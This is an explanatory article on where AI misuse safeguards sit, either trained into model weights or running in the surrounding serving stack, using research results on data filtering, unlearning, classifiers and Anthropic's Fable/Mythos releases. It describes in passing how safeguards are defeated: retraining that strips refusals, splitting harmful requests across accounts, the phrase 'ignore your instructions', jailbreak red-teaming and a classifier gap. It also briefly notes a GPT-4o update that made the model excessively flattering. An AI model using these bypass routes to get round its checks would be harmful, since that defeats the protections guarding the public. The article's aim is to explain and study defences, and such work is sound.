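# Whether AI Safeguards Reside in the Weights or in the Serving Stack

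## What lies between a request and a model's answer?

A large language model takes in text and produces text in reply; products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers try to keep people from using these models to do harm, such as writing malware or developing a biological weapon. Some of the protection comes from training the model so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. The rest comes from software and procedures around the model, which check requests and answers and block customers who break the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, likewise distinguishes safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external safeguards that monitor and control a system in use.

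The same model may run on its developer's machines, in another company's cloud, on a government network with no internet connection, or on a private person's computer. Protections trained into the model move with it, but any others are missing unless someone rebuilds them in the new location.

### The weights and the serving stack

Training produces a file of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model responds to its input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download their weights. The larger took 2.1 million hours of processor time to train. Its 116.8 billion weights take up 60.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte), so the file fits on a memory stick, and the model fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on machines with as little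 as 16 gigabytes of memory.

A weights file needs other software to load it onto processors, convert the user's text into numbers, run the calculation and convert the result back into text. The serving stack is all the software and procedures around the weights that turn a request into an answer. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model in harmful ways or to stop the model from acting in harmful ways. It can be in the weights or in the serving stack.

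Running a model does not change its weights. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, describes the models in its data-privacy documentation as stateless, meaning that they don't store requests or answers. A model that refused someone's dangerous request yesterday therefore has no record of it today, unless other software supplies the old conversation. Any safeguard that depends on a customer's history has to store that history outside the weights.

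### One request, step by step

Suppose a shopper asks the chat assistant on a pharmacy chain's website which cold remedies are safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. The chain has no model of its own, so its software sends the question through an API (application programming interface), a channel for requests between programs, to a company that runs a model. Handling the question takes about nine steps, though companies vary the order and leave some out. Only one step runs on the model's weights, and one more partly depends on them.

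The account check comes first. The request carries a key that identifies the pharmacy chain as a customer, and software checks that the account exists and is in good standing. If the company has suspended the account, the request ends there and the model never runs. The rate limit then caps how many requests, or how much text, one account may send in a minute or a day. Both checks are the kind of ordinary software any online service uses, and neither depends on what the question is about.

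In the input check, a classifier, a separate system that scores requests or answers for signs of misuse, processes the shopper's question before the model does. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of one such external guard, reports that it requires extra computation and leads to some refusals of harmless questions. A classifier is often an AI model too. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the classifiers that guard the company's Claude models are versions of Claude that Anthropic has either instructed or further trained for the purpose. This can make it unclear where the safeguard sits. The classifier may have weights, but it runs separately from the main model, and a copy of the main model's file does not include it.

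A system can pass a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with this kind of fallback in June 2026. If the classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, for example, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happens in under 5% of sessions.

Once the shopper's question passes, software places the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every request, in front of it. The pharmacy's might tell the model to discuss only medicines and to recommend a pharmacist when in doubt. The prompt's text is stored in ordinary software, and whoever controls that software can rewrite it in a minute. But its effect depends on the weights, because a model follows such instructions only as far as it has been trained to. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss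 models to give system messages priority when instructions conflict, followed by messages from the developer building on the model, and then the user's. Without such training, a shopper might well override the pharmacy's instructions by typing "ignore your instructions".

The software then runs the system prompt and the question through the model's weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A trained refusal comes from this same calculation, not from a separate component, because training has adjusted the weights to make words of refusal likely after a harmful request.

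Before the answer is returned, an output check may score it as the input check scored the question. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes one filter before the main model and one after it as the usual layout in production systems, and notes that each filter needs its own run of the guard model. The paper also objects that such filters process only the input and output text, without access to what happens inside the model.

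The answer then returns to the pharmacy's server, and the pharmacy's software displays it. At this stage the pharmacy can add its own checks. For example, it can send the text to a moderation endpoint, a classifier that some companies offer as a separate service and that the pharmacy is free to ignore.

Logging and later review happen after the shopper has read the answer. Logging means storing the request and the answer for some period. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the company stores neither. Stored records matter because some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, says that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so a system that examines each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. The announcement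 also separates storing the records from searching them, two jobs that usually go together. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse.

On Azure, Microsoft runs algorithms that look for recurring signs of abuse. If they find any, automated systems may review a sample of the customer's requests and the model's answers, followed by authorised employees if necessary. Microsoft may slow down or suspend the account if the abuse is severe or repeated. The decision takes effect at the start of the path, when the customer's next request reaches the account check or the rate limit.

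### Who does what, and on whose machines

Four parties take part in the pharmacy example. The developer trained the model, and the host runs the weights on its machines. The pharmacy chain is the operator, the business or agency that builds a product or workflow on the model. The shopper is the user, the person or program whose requests reach the model. One person or firm can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is developer, host and operator when someone types a question into ChatGPT. If a hobbyist runs gpt-oss on a home computer, OpenAI is only the developer, and the hobbyist is host, operator and user.

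An operator can get a model in four main ways. The simplest is the developer's own API, where the developer is also the host and can run every check before the answer is delivered.

Under cloud resale, another company sells access to the developer's model through its own cloud service. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure environment, where they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, and OpenAI does not receive customers' requests or the answers. Microsoft handles the filtering and abuse monitoring. It also applies default content filters to models from its wider catalogue when it serves them through an API. Resale does not always separate the developer from the traffic this completely. When Anthropic introduced a 30-day storage requirement with Fable 5, it applied the rule to both its own and third-party services.

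A closed customer network is a network that the customer, typically a defence or intelligence agency, has cut off from the public internet. The model's weights run on machines inside it. Requests and answers ordinarily stay inside too, so a developer outside the network cannot screen them as they are sent.

Self-hosting means running the weights, usually those of an open-weight model, on machines that the customer controls, which can include machines rented in a data centre. The customer loads the weights onto the machine, whereas a cloud reseller's customer rents access to a model that is already running. OpenAI does not serve the gpt-oss weights through its API or ChatGPT, so anyone who uses them must either host them or rely on another host.

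If the pharmacy chain and a defence agency stand for typical operators, the roles fall out as follows.

| Arrangement | Developer | Host | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Pharmacy chain |
| Cloud resale | OpenAI | Microsoft | Pharmacy chain |
| Closed customer network | An AI company | The agency, or a contractor or cloud company working for it | Defence agency |
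| Self-hosting | OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Pharmacy chain | Pharmacy chain |

The title of OpenAI's gpt-oss document reflects this division of roles. Developers often publish a "system card" with a new model that covers both the model and the protections around it. OpenAI called this one a "model card", explaining that other parties would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. It added that some of those parties would need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its own API and products.

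### Two questions that locate a safeguard

Two questions are enough to place most safeguards in either the weights or the serving stack. The first is whether the safeguard still works when someone copies only the weights file to a clean machine, meaning one with only the general-purpose software needed to run a model. The second is who can change the safeguard, and how quickly.

A trained refusal survives copying because it is stored entirely in the weights, so a person who downloads gpt-oss and asks it for criminal advice will, by default, get a refusal. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can change how the model responds by training a new version or returning to an old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after an update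 made the model excessively flattering and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper appeared. It can publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone install it. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model, and enough retraining will undo the refusals.

A blocked account is the opposite case. The block is an entry in a database on the host's servers, and a clean machine has no accounts to block. The host can impose or lift the block within moments without changing the model.

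Anthropic's paired releases are a less obvious case. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers a version named Claude Mythos 5. It described the two as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) repeats that description for the November 2026 versions. If the same weights serve both groups, whatever diverts a hacking request from Fable's users must lie outside those weights. That mechanism can also change quickly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July, within weeks of the launch, that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked one jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards) in over 99% of cases.

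Some safeguards that people can download are separate from the model rather than trained into it. A developer may publish a filter together with an open-weight model, for example. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off with trivial effort, and anyone who copies only the weights doesn't get the filter.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, possibly without any of the mitigations, because a thief would get the weights but not the serving stack. According to the report, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025.

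### What a usage policy does

Most developers also publish a usage policy, a set of rules for what customers may do with a model. Customers agree to the policy as part of a contract, but their agreement does not affect how the model computes an answer. If a customer asks for malware after promising not to write any, only a safeguard can intervene, whether a trained refusal, a classifier or a suspension.

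The usage policy defines what the safeguards should prevent. At Anthropic, the team that writes the policy also advises on training and runs the classifiers and account enforcement, and the company tests its models against the policy before release. A policy also gives a host contractual grounds for cutting a customer off. In its advice to operators, Anthropic warns that a breach may lead to suspension or termination of access. That warning is part of the policy, but only the suspension itself is a safeguard. The same page suggests that operators attach an identifier to each user, so that they can trace a violation to one person, and consider requiring people to sign up before using the model. Operators who follow this advice have built a safeguard, which they would not have done by merely agreeing to the terms.

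The gap between a usage policy and its enforcement is widest when people host a model themselves. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a usage policy, but when someone breaks that policy with a downloaded copy, the company receives none of the requests and has no account to suspend.

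## Which protections are trained into the weights?

Developers can add protections to the weights at each stage of training. In pretraining, the model picks up most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, a much smaller set of examples shapes how it answers. Developers can keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text, train the model to refuse, or try to remove knowledge it has already learned.

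A model may fail to help with a dangerous request because training has made it likely to decline, or because it never learned the material. Suppose a developer trains one model on text that includes research papers on a dangerous virus, and a second model on the same text without those papers. The developer then trains the first model to refuse questions about the virus. If a user asks such a question, the first model refuses, while the second gives a vague or wrong answer.

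Suppose a company downloads both models and retrains them on customer-service conversations in which the assistant always does what the customer wants. None of the conversations mentions a virus. The refusing model may now answer, because it already had the knowledge and retraining has weakened its tendency to refuse. The filtered model will still get the answer wrong until someone collects virology papers and trains it on them. But if a user pastes one of the missing papers into the prompt, the filtered model can explain it, while the original refusing model may well decline.

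### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how robust filtering is. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for some models and removed documents related to biological threats for others.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for key terms from a list, which the researchers had used another language model to compile from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. The rest went to a small classifier, which predicted whether each document was about the unwanted topics. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every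 document with two or more of the terms, between 8% and 10% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, when chance is 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that models could answer from the choices alone and built another version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area.

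O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by retraining them on documents about biological threats. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences withstood. That much retraining still takes only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and they acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to build.

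Filtering did not help when the dangerous text was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

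How much this weakness matters depends on the text. If a model can find a document with a search tool, a person probably can too, so the model may add little. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company that hosts the model itself could make use of the weakness by keeping dual-use material (which has both beneficial and harmful uses) in a separate database open only to trusted users. The safeguard would then depend on access control in the serving stack as well as on what the weights lack.

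The team also trained models on false biology, hoping to make the true version harder to learn. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

Filtering also catches a lot of harmless text and works better against some dangers than others. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering gives more durable protection when it covers an entire field of science or engineering than when it targets a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can produce toxic text without precise knowledge. Casper and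 colleagues also cite a test in which one form of filtering did not work for gpt-oss.

Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says any hacking skill the model shows probably comes from its general capabilities rather than targeted training. If so, removing documents about hacking from the training data would leave much of that skill in place.

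### Training the model to refuse

After pretraining, a developer typically trains the model on example conversations with good answers. For harmful requests, a good answer may be a refusal or a safe partial answer. For instance, if someone asks how to make chlorine gas, the model might decline to give a method but explain which cleaning products never to mix.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request. People, or another model following written guidelines, mark one answer as better. In a widely used method called direct preference optimisation, training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

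$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. A model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to request $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for a copy of the model frozen before this stage. Each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. The number $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy, and larger values allow less change. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1, which rises as the model shifts towards the preferred answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$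 means the average over all the pairs, and the minus sign makes $L$ fall as the model improves.

For a request to write malware, the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one working code. For a question about how antivirus programs detect malware, the preferred answer might be a clear explanation and the rejected one a refusal. A model trained on many such pairs learns to tell the two kinds of request apart. But the formula only compares the probabilities of answers, so a model can score well on it and still keep everything it would need to write the malware.

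Developers can also train a model to reason from a written policy. OpenAI calls its method deliberative alignment and used it for the gpt-oss models. A model first receives requests with the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning before each answer. Another model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developer keeps the best. The developer then trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the rules in the requests. Further training gives the model a higher reward for answers that comply with the policy.

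The trained model can then apply the policy without having it in the prompt, even to requests unlike any of its training examples. But changing the policy doesn't change the weights until the developer retrains the model. Training a model to reason about a policy also leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, as other refusal training does.

### Unlearning and resistance to retraining

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text, but it can easily damage the model's other abilities. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. Its WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, exactly chance, but its score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 82.4% to 28.1%.

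A gentler method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Training pushes this activity towards a random pattern when the model processes dangerous text and keeps it close to normal for other text. In the same experiments, RMU reduced the WMDP-Bio score to 44.1% and left general knowledge intact. But the score rose back to 78.3% after the researchers retrained the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers with the life-science material removed. The new data could not have taught the model the dangerous knowledge again, so that knowledge had evidently survived RMU.

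Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this kind of recovery. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by retraining a copy of the model on dangerous material, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In another, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out harmful behaviour and trains the model to behave safely anyway. O'Brien and colleagues left the simulated-attack method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made the model less fluent. Casper and colleagues think such methods can at best make harmful retraining more laborious.

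In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to stop a model from acquiring a capability after release, whereas unlearning normally deals with what a model already knows. They argue that ordinary unlearning suppresses a model's current answers but does not limit the gradients, which determine how new training data would change the weights. A model can therefore score badly on a forbidden subject and still learn it quickly.

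Their method starts by training a disposable copy of the model on sample material from the forbidden subject. The researchers record which of the copy's internal gates, units that control how much signal passes through, become more active. They then discard the copy and train the original model to push the inputs to those gates so far below zero that the gates barely respond, so later retraining has little effect through them. The same training suppresses forbidden answers and preserves normal ones.

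Li and colleagues tested this with facts about invented authors, which the models could not have known beforehand. An attacker then retrained the models on different facts about the same authors. The researchers scored how much of the new material the attacker could extract while the model remained useful for other purposes. On a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, the defence cut this score from 50.1% to 27.9%. On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, it barely changed the score, from 98.5% to 98.4%. The defence worked better at some stages of the attack when the developer had prepared with the exact facts the attacker later used, but developers can't normally know these in advance.

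In a separate test, the team tried to keep a 7-billion-parameter model from regaining dangerous biology knowledge. After 125 training updates, the model scored 34.1% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. But ordinary RMU did nearly as well, at 34.8%. The attack also lasted only 150 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

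Developers can also store dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model and then delete that part. Shilov and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only a reserved portion of the weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. Restoring the model's normal performance in biology then took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount as after strict data filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

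Reserving a portion of the model for dangerous knowledge has its main advantage over filtering when labels are unreliable. A filter lets an unlabelled dangerous document through, and the whole model learns from it. With a reserved portion, the model tends to store what it learns from such a document alongside similar material, and the developer later deletes both.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The team gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data. Producing the five versions that the team compared took five training runs with filtering, but only one with modules. When only half the training text was labeled,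 switching off modules also removed knowledge much more thoroughly than filtering did.

The results held across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, all far smaller than leading commercial models. The retraining attacks used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later refusal training would strengthen or erode the separation.

In a modular model, the safeguard can be in the weights or in the serving stack. If a developer deletes the virology module before releasing the model, every downloaded copy lacks it. If a host keeps the full model and turns the module on only for approved laboratories, the protection depends on the host's software, and a stolen copy of the weights would include the module.

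Both of these methods require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, works on finished mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts used most for dangerous text relative to ordinary text. During further training, dangerous text changes only the new experts, ordinary text changes only the old ones, and the router learns to send dangerous material to the new ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to suppress the dangerous knowledge that remains.

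On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score only from 83.2% to 62.9%, so much of the knowledge was still in the rest of the model. The RMU step brought the score down to 32.4%. General knowledge scores fell by about five points, mostly in biology and health subjects.

Jin and colleagues report that the score rose only to 42.8% after further training, but this figure is for training by the developer with the removable experts still in place. The experts absorb much of the relevant learning, and the developer deletes them before release, so an outsider who downloads the stripped model doesn't have them. When the researchers retrained the stripped model directly, its score rose to 63.0%. That is well below the 78.3% for RMU alone, but most of the protection was gone, even though the training data contained no life-science material.

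### Trained-in safeguards in current models

Developers now combine several of these methods. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its public summary of the training content describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic lists classification among its data-filtering methods in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. These descriptions reveal little about how much dangerous knowledge is missing. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no leading developer had said precisely what it filtered out or how well the filtering worked.

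Anthropic has not relied on removing hazardous knowledge from the weights. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share weights, and Anthropic offers Mythos to approved organisations for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Those weights must therefore contain much of the knowledge that Fable's additional safeguards restrict.

Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. It also answers harmful requests safely more often and refuses fewer harmless ones. The improvement extends to serious cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

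The main strength of a trained-in safeguard is that it can judge a request in context. A list of banned words can't distinguish a nurse asking about a lethal dose to avoid giving one from a person planning a poisoning, but a model can take the rest of the conversation into account. Trained-in safeguards also need no extra software.

The reliability of trained protections is hard to establish, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not prove the model is reliable in every setting. New models also do not always improve in every respect. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

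Trained-in safeguards are also slow to change. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models. Anthropic fixed most of these problems by updating the system prompt on its website, claude.ai, which is much quicker than retraining. Operators that run the same models with a different system prompt would not automatically get the correction.

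Finally, because the weights keep no record of users or past requests, someone can split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces, send them from 20 accounts and perhaps get an answer to each. The model also can't verify a user's claim to be a virologist. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This added caution is in the weights, but the flag that triggers it has to come from outside them.

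## How do classifiers check requests and answers?

A developer can update a classifier, or switch it off for one trusted customer, without retraining the main model. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, so the two models allow an unusually clear comparison of the same weights with and without certain classifiers.

### How a classifier scores a request

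An input classifier usually receives the user's latest message and the earlier conversation, since a message such as "and how long does that take?" means little by itself. It returns a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that more closely resembles the misuse in its training examples. Software acts if the score exceeds a threshold.

Many classifiers are language models with a different last step, which computes a single probability that the text breaks a rule. The developer trains it on texts that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. For each text, training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce a penalty:

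$$\ell = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's score, and $y$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The penalty for a harmful text is about 0.1 if it scores 0.9 and about 2.3 if it scores 0.1, so confident mistakes affect training the most.

Developers have few real examples of people seeking help with, say, a biological weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a way to generate artificial ones. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules describing permitted and forbidden content, and used it to produce requests and answers of both kinds. They altered these examples to create more, and added large pools of harmless text so that the classifier would not flag every mention of chemistry. If a new danger appears, the developer can amend the constitution, generate more examples and retrain only the classifier.

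To build the classifiers that guard Fable 5 against hacking requests, Anthropic started with real rule-breaking exchanges. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the two June models, the company altered these exchanges to mimic the jailbreaks that worried it most, then repeatedly added new attacks from automated programs built to defeat the classifiers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because these make widespread abuse possible.

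### Checking an answer as the model produces it

People can disguise a harmful request in many ways, but the answer is only useful to them if it contains the harmful material in some form. An output classifier therefore scores the answer. A streaming output classifier does so repeatedly while the main model is still producing tokens, and software stops the model if the score crosses the threshold. Without streaming, the host would have to either hold back every answer until it was complete or risk displaying a harmful one in full. Even with streaming, the user may see the first few lines before the answer stops.

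The 2025 system combined an input classifier with a streaming output classifier. The output classifier stopped many common jailbreaks, including prompts containing many invented examples. The input classifier could block attempts to get around the output classifier.

An output classifier that receives only the answer lacks context. A list of quantities, temperatures and times could be a recipe for bread or for an explosive, depending on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) addresses this weakness with an exchange classifier, which scores each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

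### Why most alarms are false

To set a threshold, a developer might run the classifier on 100,000 harmless requests that were not in its training data and sort them by score. If the developer is willing to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, it sets the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. The developer then runs the classifier on a separate collection of harmful requests to measure how much misuse it catches at that threshold. A lower threshold would catch more misuse but also flag more harmless requests.

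Suppose a service receives 10 million requests and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful requests. A classifier that catches 95% of them flags 95. If it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

The classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, but there are so many harmless requests that false alarms outnumber correct ones by about 105 to one. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, reviewing them all would take over 800 hours. Banning every flagged customer would punish far more innocent people than guilty ones. Withholding an answer does less damage than a ban, so a host can reasonably block a request on weaker evidence.

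Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.001% while still catching 95% of misuse would leave about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all flags would be correct. A developer can rarely achieve this by raising the threshold, because that would also let more harmful requests through. The developer usually needs a more accurate classifier.

The 95% catch rate applies to a single attempt. Someone who sent 14 versions of a harmful request, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, would have about an even chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who finds a wording that works can reuse it. But 14 attempts would produce about 13 flags, which the host could notice if it kept a record.

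### Two checks for less than the price of one

An accurate classifier is often a large model and expensive to run. Suppose it needs 20% as much computation as answering the request. Running it on everything would add 20% to the cost of the service. If a cheap check costing 1% screens all traffic and sends only the most suspicious 5% to the expensive classifier, the total is much lower:

$$1\% + (5\% \times 20\%) = 2\%$$

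The drawback is that the second classifier never receives the harmful requests that the first check misses. If the first check catches 98% of them and the second classifier catches 97% of what it receives, the combination catches about 95%. The developer therefore sets the first check's threshold low and accepts many false alarms at that stage, because the second classifier will clear most of them. If the first check flags 5% of harmless requests and the second classifier flags 2% of those, the system blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests. These catch and false-alarm rates match those in the earlier example, but the system uses a tenth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything.

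Anthropic checks for hacking requests to Fable 5 in two stages. A probe, a small classifier that uses the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic. A separate language model then examines whatever the probe flags, and the decision to block combines both results.

In tests that Anthropic reported in January 2025, attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version of Constitutional Classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak (a single technique that works on most or all forbidden requests) that drew out as much detail as an unguarded model would give. In a separate public demonstration that February, a participant did find a universal jailbreak. A later version of the classifiers was more practical, raising the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and adding 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The robustness results come from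 a different version than the refusal and computation figures, so together they do not show that one system was both robust and practical.

Perez and Sharma report that the 2026 system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or about one request in 2,000. The system uses a fortieth of the computation of their baseline exchange classifier. That baseline is not the 2025 system, so this reduction cannot be applied to the earlier 23.7% figure. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no technique got answers as detailed as an undefended model's to all eight test questions. This is a demanding definition of failure, because a technique that worked on seven questions would not count.

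### Blocking, falling back and logging

When a classifier flags an exchange, the host can block the request, hand it to a weaker model, or let the answer through and record the exchange for later review. With Fable 5, the result depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests go automatically to the latest Claude Opus model. The API blocks them by default and returns a category explaining why. Operators can opt in to automatic fallback or write their own software to retry the request elsewhere, but the classifier runs in either case.

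Fallback makes false alarms less disruptive. A student with a question about cell biology still gets a competent answer, so the developer can set a more cautious threshold than if every flag led to a refusal. But someone with harmful aims also gets an answer from the weaker model, unless that model refuses or has its own safeguards. The protection therefore depends on how much help the weaker model can give.

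Logging doesn't change the answer the user receives and can tolerate many more false alarms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. Software adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to produce only a few more tokens.

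On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, so 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false flags. That would be a lot of answers to block, but reviewers can start with the highest priority scores and leave the rest. The percentages are measured against the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both systems missed. Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse since June that other methods had not found.

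### Classifiers that an operator can ignore

A moderation endpoint is a separate service that does the same kind of scoring. An operator's software sends it a piece of text, and it returns scores for categories such as violence, self-harm and sexual content, often with a yes-or-no flag for each. The endpoint does not block anything. The operator has to write software that calls it, choose thresholds and decide what to do with a flagged message.

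Suppose the pharmacy chain's programmers send every message from the website's chat assistant to a moderation endpoint. A year later, another team builds a phone app on the same model and leaves out the moderation call because it slows replies. The endpoint is as accurate as before, but it never receives the app's messages. Only the website has the extra protection, even though both may use identical weights and the same API account.

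A developer can leave a similar gap in its own systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon classifiers were off. The gap lasted 11 months, and the company downgraded its February risk verdict after finding it. The classifiers may have worked perfectly wherever they were running, but the contractors used the model through a route that bypassed them.

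### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Distillation is the large-scale use of a model's answers to train a competing model. A fourth safeguard covered work on building the most advanced AI models. Requests in the first three areas triggered the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions with no fallback. Approved cyberdefenders received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers.

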